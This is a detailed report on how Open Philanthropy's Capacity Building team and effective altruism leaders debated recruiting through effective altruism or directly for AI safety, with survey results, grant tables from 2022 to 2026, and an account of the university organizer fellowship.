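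The value of this flexibility depends on how likely priorities are to change and how many recruits are given up for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same budget can bring ten people into AI safety directly or six through effective altruism. Each is worth 1 while working on the most important problem and 0.1 while working on anything else. If AI safety remains the most important problem, direct recruitment yields 10 and effective altruism yields 6. If another problem overtakes it early on, and only one of the ten direct recruits switches but four of the six effective altruists do, the totals are 1.9 and 4.2. Recruiting through effective altruism is then better only if the chance of such a change is above about 63%. But if the same budget could bring in nine people through effective altruism, with two-thirds of them still willing to switch, a 19% chance would be enough. Koehler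 didn't try to estimate these numbers, and small differences in them can reverse the answer.

Effective altruism also had the longer record. In the 2023 career survey, respondents named its programs far more often than the newer AI programs. Koehler credited the movement with creating fields, too. It had taken up AI risk before most people had heard of the problem, and other strange or neglected problems might get less attention if the movement shrank.

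Robinson, by then CEA's chief executive, offered his own career as evidence that some people need the broader route. A friend had spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, and had failed. Then he heard that Open Philanthropy was hiring, liked the idea of a job devoted to helping others as much as possible, and worked on global health and farm animals. At first he thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged men in the technology industry. He changed his mind after many hours of conversation with people who shared his values, often vegans, he noted, who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. The earlier commenter saw such habits as a barrier to AI safety, but they gave Robinson a reason to trust the people talking about it. Both reactions are plausible, so a funder that pays for only one route will lose people who need the other.

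### Does the answer depend on how soon AI arrives?

In a reply to Koehler, William MacAskill argued that effective altruism is a better investment the longer transformative AI takes to arrive. Over 30 years or more, priorities have time to change, a wider range of skills becomes useful, and recruits can recruit others. If it arrives within ten years, a movement devoted to AI safety looks more attractive.

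He made a partial exception for campuses. He guessed that a typical 18-year-old needs at least five years to contribute meaningfully to AI safety. If the crucial period is the next ten years, at least half of it will be over by then, so recruiting students helps mostly in scenarios where that period is longer, and there effective altruism has the advantage. Another reader thought the delay applied more to technical research than to organizing a petition or a protest. Asya Bergal later observed that many people start contributing within a year, which also weakens the exception.

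Ben West disputed the idea that long timelines make flexibility more valuable. He argued that if AI arrives quickly, the world will also change quickly, and a group that can drop everything to work on a new problem will be especially valuable. In his example, if humanity's values became fixed only one year after the first sentient language model, effective altruists could rush to work on the welfare of digital minds, whereas over 100 years an ordinary academic field would probably develop without them. West conceded that short timelines also call for more work on AI safety, but thought effective altruism could still be the better focus.

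MacAskill supported a significant shift toward AI but didn't know whether the movement would go too far or not far enough. Koehler, who was more cautious, also thought the movement should shift some resources, and guessed without confidence that "a modest reallocation" was right.

### Berger's working group

Koehler wrote the memo several months before it appeared in June 2023. In March of that year, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited seven people to discuss the same question. Three were his colleagues: Claire Zabel and James Snowden, who ran the two community programs, and Bastian Stern, who organized the group's work. Max Dalton and Nicole Ross came from CEA, Bowerman from 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

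The eight members exchanged memos, gathered a little evidence on how FTX had affected opinions of effective altruism, and met twice. Stern writes that they stopped there partly because they had trouble finding disagreements that would affect anyone's decisions. They then filled in an anonymous survey, giving quick answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The group made no decisions, and many of the proposals were up to other organizations.

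| Proposal or statement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Shift outreach from effective altruism toward its causes (5 = no change) | seven from 6 to 8, one 3 |
| Replace at least one EA Global with a conference on existential or AI risk | all from 7 to 9 |
| Run only cause-specific conferences | 3 agreed, 5 disagreed |
| Generously fund promising AI safety community building | 7 agreed, 1 neutral |
| Stop funding effective altruism group organizers | seven from 1 to 3, one 5 |
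| Create a separate Open Philanthropy program for effective altruism as such | 5 agreed, 2 disagreed, 1 neutral |
| Much outreach understates its concern with existential risk, in a problematic way | 6 agreed, 2 disagreed |
| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on existential risk | 5 agreed, 2 disagreed, 1 neutral |
| Stop using the term "effective altruism" | all from 0 to 3 |

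The answers to the first question agree that outreach should shift toward specific causes, but not on how far. Suppose that 70% of outreach used effective altruism's name at the time. Since 10 meant framing all outreach in terms of causes, an answer of 6, taken literally, would lower this to 56%, and an answer of 8 would lower it to 28%. The members surely didn't mean their quick answers so exactly, and someone who wanted a cautious experiment could have given nearly the same number as someone who wanted to transform the movement.

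Several members worried about cutting back on outreach that had worked. They agreed that a "non-trivial fraction" of effective altruist outreach still deserved support. The phrase shocked one reader, who took it to mean a very small share, but the near-unanimous support for group organizers suggests that most members meant a larger one.

### Were recruiters open about their motives?

The vote on understated motives is the most uncomfortable result for people who favored recruiting through effective altruism. Three of the eight members worked at CEA or 80,000 Hours, which did much of this outreach. Only two members disagreed with the criticism, so at least one of those three did not disagree.

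80,000 Hours' web director, who was not in the group, responded to the report by saying that the organization was already open about its views. On its page about the world's most pressing problems, it ranked existential risks highest, with AI first, and explained why. One survey respondent gave the same reason for not asking 80,000 Hours to say more. But the web director admitted that the front page and the start of the career guide contained little about this, and 80,000 Hours soon added explanations to both.

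It didn't want to write only for people who already worried about existential risk, because there were very few of them and much of its value came from persuading others. It also said it might change its mind about which problems were most pressing. These are reasonable grounds for writing for a general audience, provided that readers can easily find out what the author hopes to persuade them of.

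A reader commenting on Robinson's 2024 post argued that funders who want to recruit people to work on existential risk should do so under that name. The reader added that funders who judge community builders by which causes their members choose shouldn't present the result as general effective altruism. This is a reason to keep the two kinds of recruitment separate, but not to spend less on either.

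### The organizers' objections

The EA NYC organizer who had asked Open Philanthropy about its two community programs objected that nobody in the group ran a local community. Organizers in New York dealt with hundreds of people at different stages of involvement and were often the first to introduce them to effective altruism and its causes. The organizer did not think good strategy required such experience, but feared that people without it would judge less accurately. The group's report gives this worry some support, because it mentions research on how FTX had affected outsiders' opinions but no comparable effort to learn what happens to people who join a local group.

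The organizer also said a funder could shift toward causes in two ways. It could pay an established group to start new programs on AI or pandemics, or it could let the group close and pay new people to start another. The organizer feared the second option because a regional group may have spent years finding volunteers and learning how to run events, and a new AI safety group in the same city would have to repeat that work.

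Another reader saw an advantage in starting new groups. An established group's habits and reputation may make it harder to attract people who don't share effective altruism's culture. Philosophy students who have run a group for five years know how to organize events, but they don't necessarily know how to interest a machine learning professor. The better choice probably depends on whether a program needs experienced organizers or a new audience.

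Other readers complained that several members were current or former trustees or senior executives of Effective Ventures, which the British charity regulator was scrutinizing. They also objected that nobody represented animal welfare or a large global health organization, though Snowden ran the global health community program, so the group was not made up entirely of longtermists. One reader asked whether "constituent causes" really meant AI safety, and whether a funder should lead such an important discussion. Another urged everyone to move slowly because staff at these organizations already felt insecure and because high-level strategic views tend to change.

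### A larger group of leaders

A bigger survey followed in August 2023, before the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023), the meeting was held to help key people in community building make better plans for the next two years. CEA's organizers invited 45 people to take the survey, and 41 answered. All eight members of Berger's group were on the list of invitees, along with Koehler and Robinson, so the survey was not an independent second opinion.

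Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI safety should include many more people who are not effective altruists | 5.7 |
| Most effective altruism outreach should discuss AI safety | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should leave out effective altruist ideas | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate student groups for each | 5.4 |
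| The movement should focus more on building particular fields than on building effective altruism | 4.7 |
| Some effective altruist principles should be a core part of AI safety | 4.6 |
| Conferences on particular causes should replace every EA Global | 3.1 |

These leaders wanted AI safety to be independent of effective altruism, but they wanted effective altruism to stay involved in AI safety. People who came to effective altruism to compare causes would therefore still hear about AI, but people recruited for AI would hear little about comparing causes. This arrangement makes sense for people who consider AI the most important problem, though it would do less to reassure the New York organizer. The leaders themselves thought, on average, that 47% of the movement's resources should go toward reducing existential risk from AI.

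They also disagreed a good deal. When asked what mistakes the movement might be making, three people said it was swinging too hard toward AI safety. Another answer was that it had not reacted enough to AI's progress.

CEA's organizers sent a separate survey to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. Michel Justen, Ollie Base and Angelina Li of CEA reported that most respondents thought organizations with effective altruism in their branding should usually drop it if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. But most also thought that contact with effective altruism improved people's AI safety work, for example by teaching them to set priorities and take risks seriously. Some mentioned harms, such as an association with cults or a pull toward abstract research. CEA had chosen experts its staff knew, and the organizers warned that they were less likely to know experts who thought effective altruism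 made AI safety work worse.

### What happened to the proposed conference?

All eight members of Berger's group had supported replacing one of CEA's three annual EA Global conferences with one on existential or AI risk. Stern called it their most concrete recommendation. He thought they mainly wanted to learn from the attempt and were less sure that the change should be permanent.

CEA limited the program of its Bay Area conference to AI, other global catastrophic risks, and related work such as policy and community building. Most people at that conference already worked on these risks. Robinson later said CEA's reasons were its funder's priorities, the usual attendees, and its own interest in trying conferences on particular causes. A critic who ran another community-building organization called the decision corrosive to a broad effective altruism and would have preferred CEA to leave such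 events to others.

CEA kept the name EA Global because it didn't want to create a new brand for a trial. Its staff also doubted that a conference on "global catastrophic risks" would attract many people who wouldn't otherwise come, since the field hardly existed outside effective altruism. They thought a conference on AI safety alone might reach outsiders, but they did not feel qualified to run one without help from an AI safety organization.

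The conference took place on February 2–4, 2024, with 820 attendees. *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (2024) reports feedback from 184 of them. Thirty-seven percent found it more valuable than a standard EA Global, 34% about as valuable and 9% less valuable. The remaining 20% had never been to one. Respondents were slightly more likely to recommend the conference than respondents at the three 2023 conferences were to recommend theirs, but they made fewer new connections than respondents at the 2023 Bay Area event.

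About 90% of respondents said they would probably have come without the special focus. A couple of people with more than 15 years of work experience said they had come because of it, though CEA pointed out that the focus might have kept away similar people from other fields.

In *Announcing EA Global 2025*, Harling (2024) wrote that CEA dropped the focus for 2025 because it now wanted to build a community around effective altruism's principles, and because most of the 2024 attendees would have come to an ordinary conference.

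The second reason is weaker than it looks, because CEA kept the old name and a single admissions process. So it mostly tested whether existing effective altruists liked a narrower conference, and they did, by a modest margin. The argument for recruiting through causes concerns people who would never apply to something called EA Global, so their absence is weak evidence about whether a conference with a different name could attract them.

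### Keeping effective altruism broad after 2023

CEA had been open to changing direction while it looked for a new chief executive, but Robinson decided against it. In his August 2024 post, he committed CEA to a "principles-first" approach, meaning it would promote a way of choosing causes rather than particular causes. He named four principles: helping more people is better than helping fewer, thinking should aim at the truth, help should go to those who need it most even if they are distant or different, and limited resources force people to set priorities.

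Robinson thought funders should pay to recruit people both through effective altruism and for particular causes. He did not claim that the first was better, but he thought CEA already had the staff and programs for it. He accepted that a narrow field can build expertise more easily and that a scandal in AI safety could hurt animal welfare campaigners in a shared movement. But he thought a community devoted only to making AI safe would be worse at noticing other problems that advanced technology might create. He added that people in a shared movement can learn from each other, as when AI safety advocates asked animal campaigners how to put pressure on companies.

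CEA was committed to breadth but gave some causes more time than others. At the 2023 EA Global conferences, a third of the main-stage program dealt with questions common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animals. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, and said CEA's main funder was one reason. He wrote that it would feel wrong to spend the Capacity Building team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare.

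In 2025 CEA began its first concerted effort to enlarge the movement since FTX's collapse. *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, again ruled out "becoming an AI org". *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that participation grew by 20–25% in 2025 at each level of involvement in CEA's programs, against a target of 7.5–10%, while comparable spending rose by 0.4%. This is good evidence that the effective altruism name was not too damaged to attract people. It is weaker evidence that effective altruism is the better way to recruit, because CEA was recovering from two years of decline and counted participation in its own programs, not what participants went on to do.

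80,000 Hours instead made AI its focus. Koehler (2025) still wanted its web team to teach effective altruist ideas and encourage people to join the movement, arguing in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that this would help with AI. Others thought the movement was losing its purpose. Mjreard described in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now saw themselves only as AI safety people, as if the ideas had been useful for finding the right problem and were no longer needed. Koehler replied that every organization needs an intermediate goal. 80,000 Hours had once counted career changes and now helped people work on AI, but the aim was still to do good.

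MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, wanted the movement to change in another way, by sending people to problems that AI safety normally leaves out, such as the welfare of AI systems or the use of AI to seize power. He thought the movement could add more there because, by October 2025, AI safety had its own institutions and plenty of recruits, and some employers offered new technical researchers about $1 million a year, including stock. He suggested that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly outside the movement's established causes, rising to 30% or more. He supported Robinson's approach but worried that "principles-first" could become an excuse for keeping the same list of causes.

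This is a better argument for effective altruism than the claim that it produces AI safety researchers, which specialized programs can now do as well. But MacAskill admitted that the newer fields had few organizations that could hire people, so most recruits would need to do something else first and switch later. The plan works only if they remain willing to switch.

hbesceli (2026), who ran CEA's grants for local group organizers from 2018 to 2021, doubted that the movement was still good at producing such people. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* supported a community based on principles but argued that CEA's emphasis on growth was undermining it. hbesceli had judged the grants mainly by case studies of members who had found promising jobs, which in retrospect seemed a mistake. Organizers often gave members career advice, and their own funding could depend on what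 the members decided. hbesceli would be wary of sending students to a university career counselor who worked on those terms, and thought that anyone whose real aim was to recruit for AI safety would be "more honest" to do so directly.

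## What did the program pay for?

Effective altruism was getting most of the money while the movement's leaders debated whether to recruit through it or through particular causes. In 2022 the Capacity Building team's published grants came to about $104 million, of which roughly two-thirds went to effective altruist organizations, groups and events, and about 2% to organizations devoted to AI. By early 2026, most of the team's largest grantees worked mainly on AI.

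The examples below come from Good Ventures' *Grants Database* and from Open Philanthropy's own grants data.

| Type | Recipient or purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community organizations | CEA, general support | March 2022 | $26 million |
| | 80,000 Hours, general support | May 2023 | $5.6 million |
| | CEA, general support | May 2024 | $23.2 million |
| Workspaces | CEA, Harvard Square coworking space | August 2022 | $8.9 million |
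| | Lightcone, general support | September 2022 | $4.5 million |
| | Constellation, coworking space | May 2023 | $3 million |
| Research training | MATS, four grants from the AI program | 2022 | $5.1 million |
| | Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, later Pivotal | May 2023 | $286,500 |
| Courses | BlueDot Impact, general support | June 2022 | $2 million |
| | BlueDot Impact, general support | 2023 | $388,890 |
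| Workshops and camps | Atlas Fellowship | March 2022 | $5 million |
| | Global Challenges Project | March 2023 | $687,589 |
| | University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory | May 2023 | $285,000 |
| Individuals | Early-career scholarships | February 2022 | $4.8 million |
| | Undergraduate scholarships | June 2022 | $2.2 million |
| | Century Fellowship | June 2022 | $1 million |

### Organizations and offices

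The largest grants kept existing organizations running. Most were for general support, which recipients could spend as they chose. CEA received at least one such grant every year from 2017 to 2024. Open Philanthropy also lists much smaller grants to CEA for particular purposes, such as $38,350 to support *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk.

80,000 Hours received $1.25 million in general support in May 2022 and $3 million for marketing in June, according to Good Ventures. Claire Zabel had just identified advertising as one of the areas to expand. 80,000 Hours received two more general support grants in 2023, the second for $4.25 million in October.

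Some grants supported the movement's legal and financial infrastructure. Effective Ventures, the legal home of CEA and 80,000 Hours, got $11.4 million in December 2022, the month after FTX collapsed. It later got another $460,000 to help pay for turning CEA into a separate organization, according to Good Ventures.

EA Funds received $7.8 million to pass on to other projects. According to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*, the money was for two of EA Funds' four funds, the Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund paid Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo, to do AI safety research. A grant with "effective altruism" in its title could therefore pay for work on AI.

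Offices were among the most expensive items. The $8.9 million coworking space at Harvard Square cost more than four times that year's grant to BlueDot. Constellation, in Berkeley, houses several AI safety organizations and runs fellowships and workshops for people who want to join them. Open Philanthropy lists a much smaller amount, $135,378, for a shared office in Toronto run by Effective Altruism Canada.

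Funding an office costs a lot of money but takes relatively little of a grantmaker's time, so it does well on Zabel's measure of impact per hour of scarce labor. But it is harder to undo than funding a course or a conference, as Open Philanthropy found with Wytham Abbey.

Open Philanthropy reported giving Lightcone another $2.96 million over two years, including $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. Lightcone later lost its funding when the main donor stopped supporting some areas.

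### Research training and courses

The grants for MATS, the training program for researchers, are easy to miss because they came from Open Philanthropy's AI program and are listed under a different heading. The four grants in 2022 also went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, AI Safety Support and the AI company Conjecture, rather than to an organization called MATS. Open Philanthropy lists two more grants in mid-2023, totaling $1.7 million, for the fourth round of MATS.

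The Capacity Building team also paid for programs similar to MATS. One was ARENA, which teaches the machine learning engineering needed for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy announced its support for ARENA in the same newsletter as a new grant to BlueDot. Another program, LASR Labs, got $288,732 for a research fellowship around April 2024. Whether a program was classed as AI research, like MATS, or capacity building, like ARENA, seems to have depended on which team handled the grant, since nothing about the programs themselves obviously explains the difference.

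BlueDot's $2 million grant in 2022 was the team's largest AI-specific grant that year. Its much smaller grant in 2023 doesn't necessarily mean the funder had lost interest, since a large grant can cover an organization's expenses for more than a year.

Other fellowships began with existential risk in general and later turned to AI. In March 2022 the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative got $509,543 for a summer research program. It later became ERA, and in early 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.3 million for its "AI Fellowships". The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, a summer research fellowship for undergraduate and graduate students, kept its broader name. Its grant rose from $285,000 in 2023 to $301,800 in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy.

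### Workshops and camps

Grants to the Global Challenges Project changed in the same way. The March 2023 grant paid for several effective altruism community-building projects, including a summer program for leaders of effective altruism groups and a mentorship program, according to Longterm Wiki's *Global Challenges Project — General Support*. The next grant, probably made in March 2024, was narrower. It provided $441,000 for student workshops on reducing risks from AI and biotechnology, according to Good Ventures. A third grant provided $496,000 for workshops on AI safety and biosecurity, according to Longterm Wiki's *Global Challenges Project — General Support (November 2024)*.

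These grants were fairly similar in size, so the annual amounts don't show that the money shifted from training effective altruist organizers to teaching students about two particular dangers.

In 2022 the team also spent heavily on programs for teenagers. It gave $6.8 million to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships and a summer program, and $4.7 million to the European Summer Program on Rationality. Smaller grants to another rationality camp and to Non-trivial, which ran an online fellowship, brought the total to about $13 million, more than six times BlueDot's grant. Atlas received another $2 million in 2023, according to Open Philanthropy, and Non-trivial's grant fell from about $1 million to $315,894.

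Some programs recruited people outside the movement's usual countries. Condor Camp is a summer program for Brazilian students interested in working on existential risk. Open Philanthropy lists $189,000 for mentoring and online courses by Carreras con Impacto, a Spanish-language program. A fellowship on the future of AI at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, got $390,155.

The team also paid for videos, which reach far more people than a camp but usually affect each of them much less. In 2023 it gave $1.7 million to the science channel Kurzgesagt and $1 million to Rational Animations.

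### Money for individuals

A scholarship or career-transition grant pays for someone's time while they study, try out a new field or look for a job. Some appear in the grants data under a person's name. In 2022, for example, two people got about $50,000 each for career transitions, one from the AI program and the other from the Capacity Building team. But most individual awards are grouped into larger entries, such as the single $4.8 million entry for early-career scholarships, which supported many people.

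These awards are also hard to classify. Julia Karbing, a 2022 Century Fellow, had run the effective altruism group in Oxford for a year. Her fellowship was formally part of effective altruism community growth, but Open Philanthropy explains that she used it to start AI Safety Hub. That September, the AI program gave the new organization $235,000.

By 2024 the team was also paying other organizations to help people change careers. It gave Consultants for Impact $318,000 for a career-transition fellowship, according to Open Philanthropy.

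### Renewals and open calls

Grants like CEA's are renewals, so the grantmakers already know the organization and mainly have to decide how much more it could do with the next budget. The public description often contains little beyond the recipient's name, the amount and the date of the previous grant.

In an open call, the funder describes the kind of project it wants and anyone can propose one. The funder may then have to assess an unfamiliar person with an untested idea. To keep this manageable, the team's 2021 call for outreach projects first asked for a proposal of under 750 words, and requested more only if the idea looked promising. Someone who was unsure about starting a project could apply for a "planning grant" to explore it for up to three months.

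About a year after the call opened, Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, reported what had happened to the 94 applications:

| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Apparently unrelated to effective altruism or longtermism | 24 |
| Funded | 25 |
| Rejected | 28 |
| Referred to EA Funds | 15 |
| Still under evaluation or withdrawn | 2 |

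The team had given out more than $5 million, or about $200,000 per funded project. Around a fifth of that went to two of Rose's examples, the magazine *Asterisk* ($730,000) and the Apollo Fellowship, a summer program for young competitive debaters ($321,838). CEA's renewal in March 2022 was about five times the total the call had funded in its first year.

Rose wrote in August 2022 that the quality and number of applications, not a shortage of money, kept the call so small and would do so for the foreseeable future. FTX collapsed three months later.

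### How the wording of the calls changed

The original call was for outreach and community-building projects that "look good on a longtermist worldview". Projects didn't have to mention longtermism. A general course on effective altruism or a program about a single cause could qualify if the grantmakers thought it would help the long-run future.

Rose's update kept this standard and added a list of projects the team was keen to see. The list began with in-person programs for promising people of high-school age and up, followed by efforts to bring people into AI safety research. The rest closely matched Zabel's list from March, except for work on other longtermist causes. In a reply to a reader, Rose said the team had recently been particularly excited about outreach in non-Western and non-English-speaking countries.

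In about May 2024, Open Philanthropy was still inviting proposals for "engaging young people or developing/distributing content", apparently the same call under a plainer description. Two new calls then replaced it:

| | AI call | Companion call |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from transformative AI | Effective altruism, catastrophic risks, biosecurity, forecasting, AI tools for better reasoning, and related areas |
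| What it covers | Training, events, groups, media, career advice, online platforms, offices and almost anything else that builds capacity | Programs and events |

The AI call invites projects that bring new people into work on these risks, support those already doing it, or contribute to public discussion of AI's possible effects, good and bad. Open Philanthropy doesn't ask whether a project looks good to a longtermist, and applicants don't need a connection with effective altruism. The call's examples include a conference for economists, a retreat for law students, a course for software engineers who want to work on security, and an event bringing together researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. None is aimed at high-school students, who had been near the center of the team's plans two years earlier.

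The AI call is broader than the companion call, which doesn't cover media. Someone who wants to start a podcast about AI risk can apply through the AI call, but for a podcast about effective altruism they have to use the team's general application form.

The same team runs both calls, and Open Philanthropy tells applicants that their choice of call is unlikely to affect the outcome. But the wording affects who thinks of applying. A security engineer who has never heard of longtermism would probably think the AI call was meant for people like her, but not the 2021 call.

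### How much went to effective altruism, and how much to AI?

The estimates here sort grants into three groups. A grant is AI-specific if its stated purpose or the recipient's main work concerns AI. Otherwise, it is effective altruist if it went to an effective altruist organization or if effective altruism was its stated purpose. The third group contains everything else, including rationality camps, general work on existential risk, student-group funding that covered several subjects, and scholarships that didn't specify a field.

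Here is the result for 46 published grants from 2022, each worth more than $30,000:

| Group | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist | $69 million | 66% |
| AI-specific | $2 million | 2% |
| Neither | $33 million | 32% |

Grants to BlueDot make up the whole AI figure. BlueDot was only the ninth-largest recipient among organizations, behind CEA, Effective Ventures, EA Funds, the Atlas Fellowship, the European Summer Program on Rationality, Lightcone, 80,000 Hours and Should We Studio, a video company.

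Some of the sorting is debatable. The Harvard Square office counts as effective altruism spending because CEA received the money, though it was presumably also useful to students interested in AI. Moving it into the third group lowers effective altruism's share to 58%. Many of the scholarships and some of EA Funds' regrants probably went to people working on AI, so 2% understates how much the program supported the field.

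The larger problem is that the AI program also paid for training. In 2022 it spent about $10 million on training, including MATS, fellowships for PhD students, and an AI program for policymakers at the Wilson Center in Washington. Adding that money raises the AI total to $12 million, still only about a sixth of the effective altruist total.

This matters even more for comparisons between years, because by 2026 MATS was one of the Capacity Building team's largest grantees. If the team had paid for MATS in 2022, AI's share of its grants would have been 6% or 7% instead of 2%, even though MATS would have trained no more people. Some of the later growth in the team's AI spending may therefore reflect a change in which team paid.

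Estimates for the other years are rougher. CEARCH found that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building grants tripled between 2021 and 2022, then fell to twice their 2021 level in 2023. If the 2022 total was $104 million, the totals were about $35 million in 2021 and $69 million in 2023. For 2024, it seems reasonable to assume a total between that and the roughly $150 million the team gave in 2025. The "at least" figures include only some of the larger grants.

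| Year | Estimated total | Effective altruist | AI-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $35 million | at least $7.5 million (21%) | no firm estimate |
| 2022 | $104 million | $69 million (66%) | $2 million (2%) |
| 2023 | $69 million | at least $32 million (46%) | at least $4 million (5%) |
| 2024 | $69–150 million | at least $23 million (16–34%) | no firm estimate |

The 2021 figure includes only general support for CEA, so the true share was surely higher. It was probably closer to the 2022 share, since the AI training programs were just starting.

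In 2023, CEA, 80,000 Hours and EA Funds together received about $31 million. Constellation accounts for most of the AI figure. That leaves roughly half of the year's estimated spending uncategorized. Some of it certainly went to other effective altruist projects, so effective altruism's share could have fallen by 20 percentage points from the year before or stayed the same.

The 2024 figure consists entirely of grants to CEA, which received more that year than in 2023. A $16 million grant to Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, belongs in neither group. Open Philanthropy dates that grant to October, and it could easily have been a tenth or more of the year's spending.

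These data show that effective altruism dominated the program in 2022 and that its largest organization still received a great deal of money two years later, but not how fast the AI share grew. The changing purposes of grants to the Global Challenges Project and ERA are better evidence that a shift was happening by 2024, although the grants were small.

### Traps in the grants data

Program names are too unreliable to improve these estimates. Open Philanthropy's new name appears on grants made before the name change, and Good Ventures files CEA's $26 million grant under "Effective Giving and Careers", the current name of the global health program. Program names are also a poor guide to a recipient's work. Giving What We Can, which runs a donation pledge, once received $600,000 from the program for catastrophic risks.

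Grant dates can also make yearly totals misleading. Both years of the $7.8 million for EA Funds are counted in February 2022, although half of the money was presumably for the second year. Adding up grants by date will therefore show a jump in 2022 followed by a fall, even though the recipient's actual budget may have been steady. Totals from the database also differ from the team's own count of its commitments. Zabel put the team's commitments at $65 million or more for the first part of 2022, but the published grants from January to March total only about $47 million. Her figure for 2021 was $60 million, well above the $35 million implied by CEARCH's ratios. Some commitments probably appeared under later dates, and others may never have been published.

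By 2025 the funder was publishing grants more slowly, and the database may have been missing up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. For recent years, the funder's own totals are a better guide to scale than an outsider's sum of the published grants.

### The portfolio in 2025 and 2026

The Capacity Building team gave away at least $150 million in 2025, about 50% more than its published grants for 2022. In March 2026, its 11 staff made up a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers. If all of the team's 2025 grants count toward the funder's AI safety total for that year, the team also handled a little over a third of that total.

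By then the team described itself as mostly focused on AI. Its biggest grantees were MATS, CEA, Constellation, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, the London Initiative for Safe AI, the Tarbell fellowship for journalists who cover AI, and events run by the research organization FAR.AI. Seven of these eight focus on AI, whereas in 2022 no AI organization would have been among the top eight. The team also funded many university groups.

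CEA is the exception. The program thus came to concentrate on AI without giving up its biggest investment in effective altruism.

In its spring 2026 hiring announcement, Coefficient Giving said it expected its grants on catastrophic risks to grow significantly beyond that year's total of about $1 billion. Capacity building was one of five teams seeking staff, and each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. Kairos, which supports AI safety student groups, received a two-year commitment of $50 million. That is about $25 million a year, roughly what CEA received in 2024.

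## How were student organizers funded, and why was that work handed to others?

From 2022 to 2025, before Kairos took over much of the work, the Capacity Building team funded student groups directly. Its University Organizer Fellowship paid organizers for their time and covered expenses for groups focused on effective altruism, AI safety or related subjects. At the end of 2024, the team stopped taking applications from effective altruism groups and stopped offering stipends to undergraduates. It closed the program in July 2025. Both times, it said it still thought student groups were very valuable.

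### Why CEA gave up the work in 2022

The fellowship replaced a Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) program that paid organizers at a limited set of "focus universities". The head of CEA's groups team explained in *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming* that the team had been trying to support focus university groups, new university groups, and city and national groups all at once. Demand for basic services at the focus universities had more than tripled in a year, which left the staff little time to try anything new.

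CEA also had evidence that other organizations were supporting organizers better. In January 2022 it asked some full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the support they had received on a scale of 1 to 7. CEA's services averaged 4.2 and other people's 5.1. Organizers at an earlier stage gave averages of 4.8 and 5.4. CEA noted that it had divided its own services into finer categories, which may have lowered their scores. Organizers had said they wanted more management, but weekly remote calls with a manager helped them less than CEA had hoped.

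CEA thought Open Philanthropy was better placed to pay ambitious organizers. It also worried that seeming to own the whole area discouraged others from experimenting. It kept its program for new university groups and still offered grants for expenses.

### Who could apply, and what they got

The new fellowship was open to organizers at almost any university in the world. In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel invited applications from groups focused on effective altruism, longtermism, rationality, AI safety, forecasting and similar subjects, including effective altruism groups that cared mainly about present-day problems. Few student groups then focused on a particular risk, so the team expected to learn a lot from funding some that did.

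Bergal looked for organizers who were open-minded, understood their subject, would not put people off, and cared about their group. She added the last requirement after a reader pointed out that her original list could describe friendly, hardworking philosophers who didn't behave any more ethically than other people. She treated ambition as a bonus, because she thought an energetic organizer who understood the ideas poorly could do more damage than a lazy one by misrepresenting those ideas to more people. She was less strict about groups in places where few people had heard of the ideas. By then the team had evaluated 78 organizers and offered funding to 47, or 60%.

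By late 2024 Open Philanthropy was advertising these typical rates:

| Organizer | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time undergraduate | $21–27 an hour | £15–19 an hour |
| Other part-time organizer | $25–32 an hour | £18–23 an hour |
| Full-time organizer, baseline | $5,500–7,000 a month | £4,000–5,000 a month |

Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. An American undergraduate who organized for ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year would have received $6,300 to $8,100, usually as a single grant. Groups could also get money for food, supplies and other expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year. Full-time organizers could earn up to 25% more if their work required technical expertise.

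Zabel argued for paying organizers well because she thought a group's quality depended heavily on them. She was fairly confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than median. At 300 hours a year, the raise costs $4,500. Twenty such raises cost $90,000 and, on her assumption, produce one additional very strong group, with perhaps more than twice as many strong members as a median one. Zabel didn't publish the team's estimates of what those members were worth, partly because the estimates included sensitive judgments. She wasn't sure higher pay would have that large an effect, but thought the experiment was worth trying for a few years.

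She had also considered how the payments would look. She generally preferred explaining unusual spending to giving up good ideas for fear of disapproval. She thought paying organizers well would seem more natural in an AI safety group than in an effective altruism group, because people associate AI with high salaries and an AI safety group doesn't imply that it has found the best use of money.

Open Philanthropy reported that the fellowship had cost about $5.9 million by April 2024 and listed more than 100 places where it had supported groups, from Harvard to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. That averages roughly $50,000 per place. Although university groups were the most common answer in the team's 2023 career survey, the fellowship had cost less than the single grant for a coworking space at Harvard Square. But it required the team to deal with many students, most of whom would graduate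 within a few years and leave their groups to someone new.

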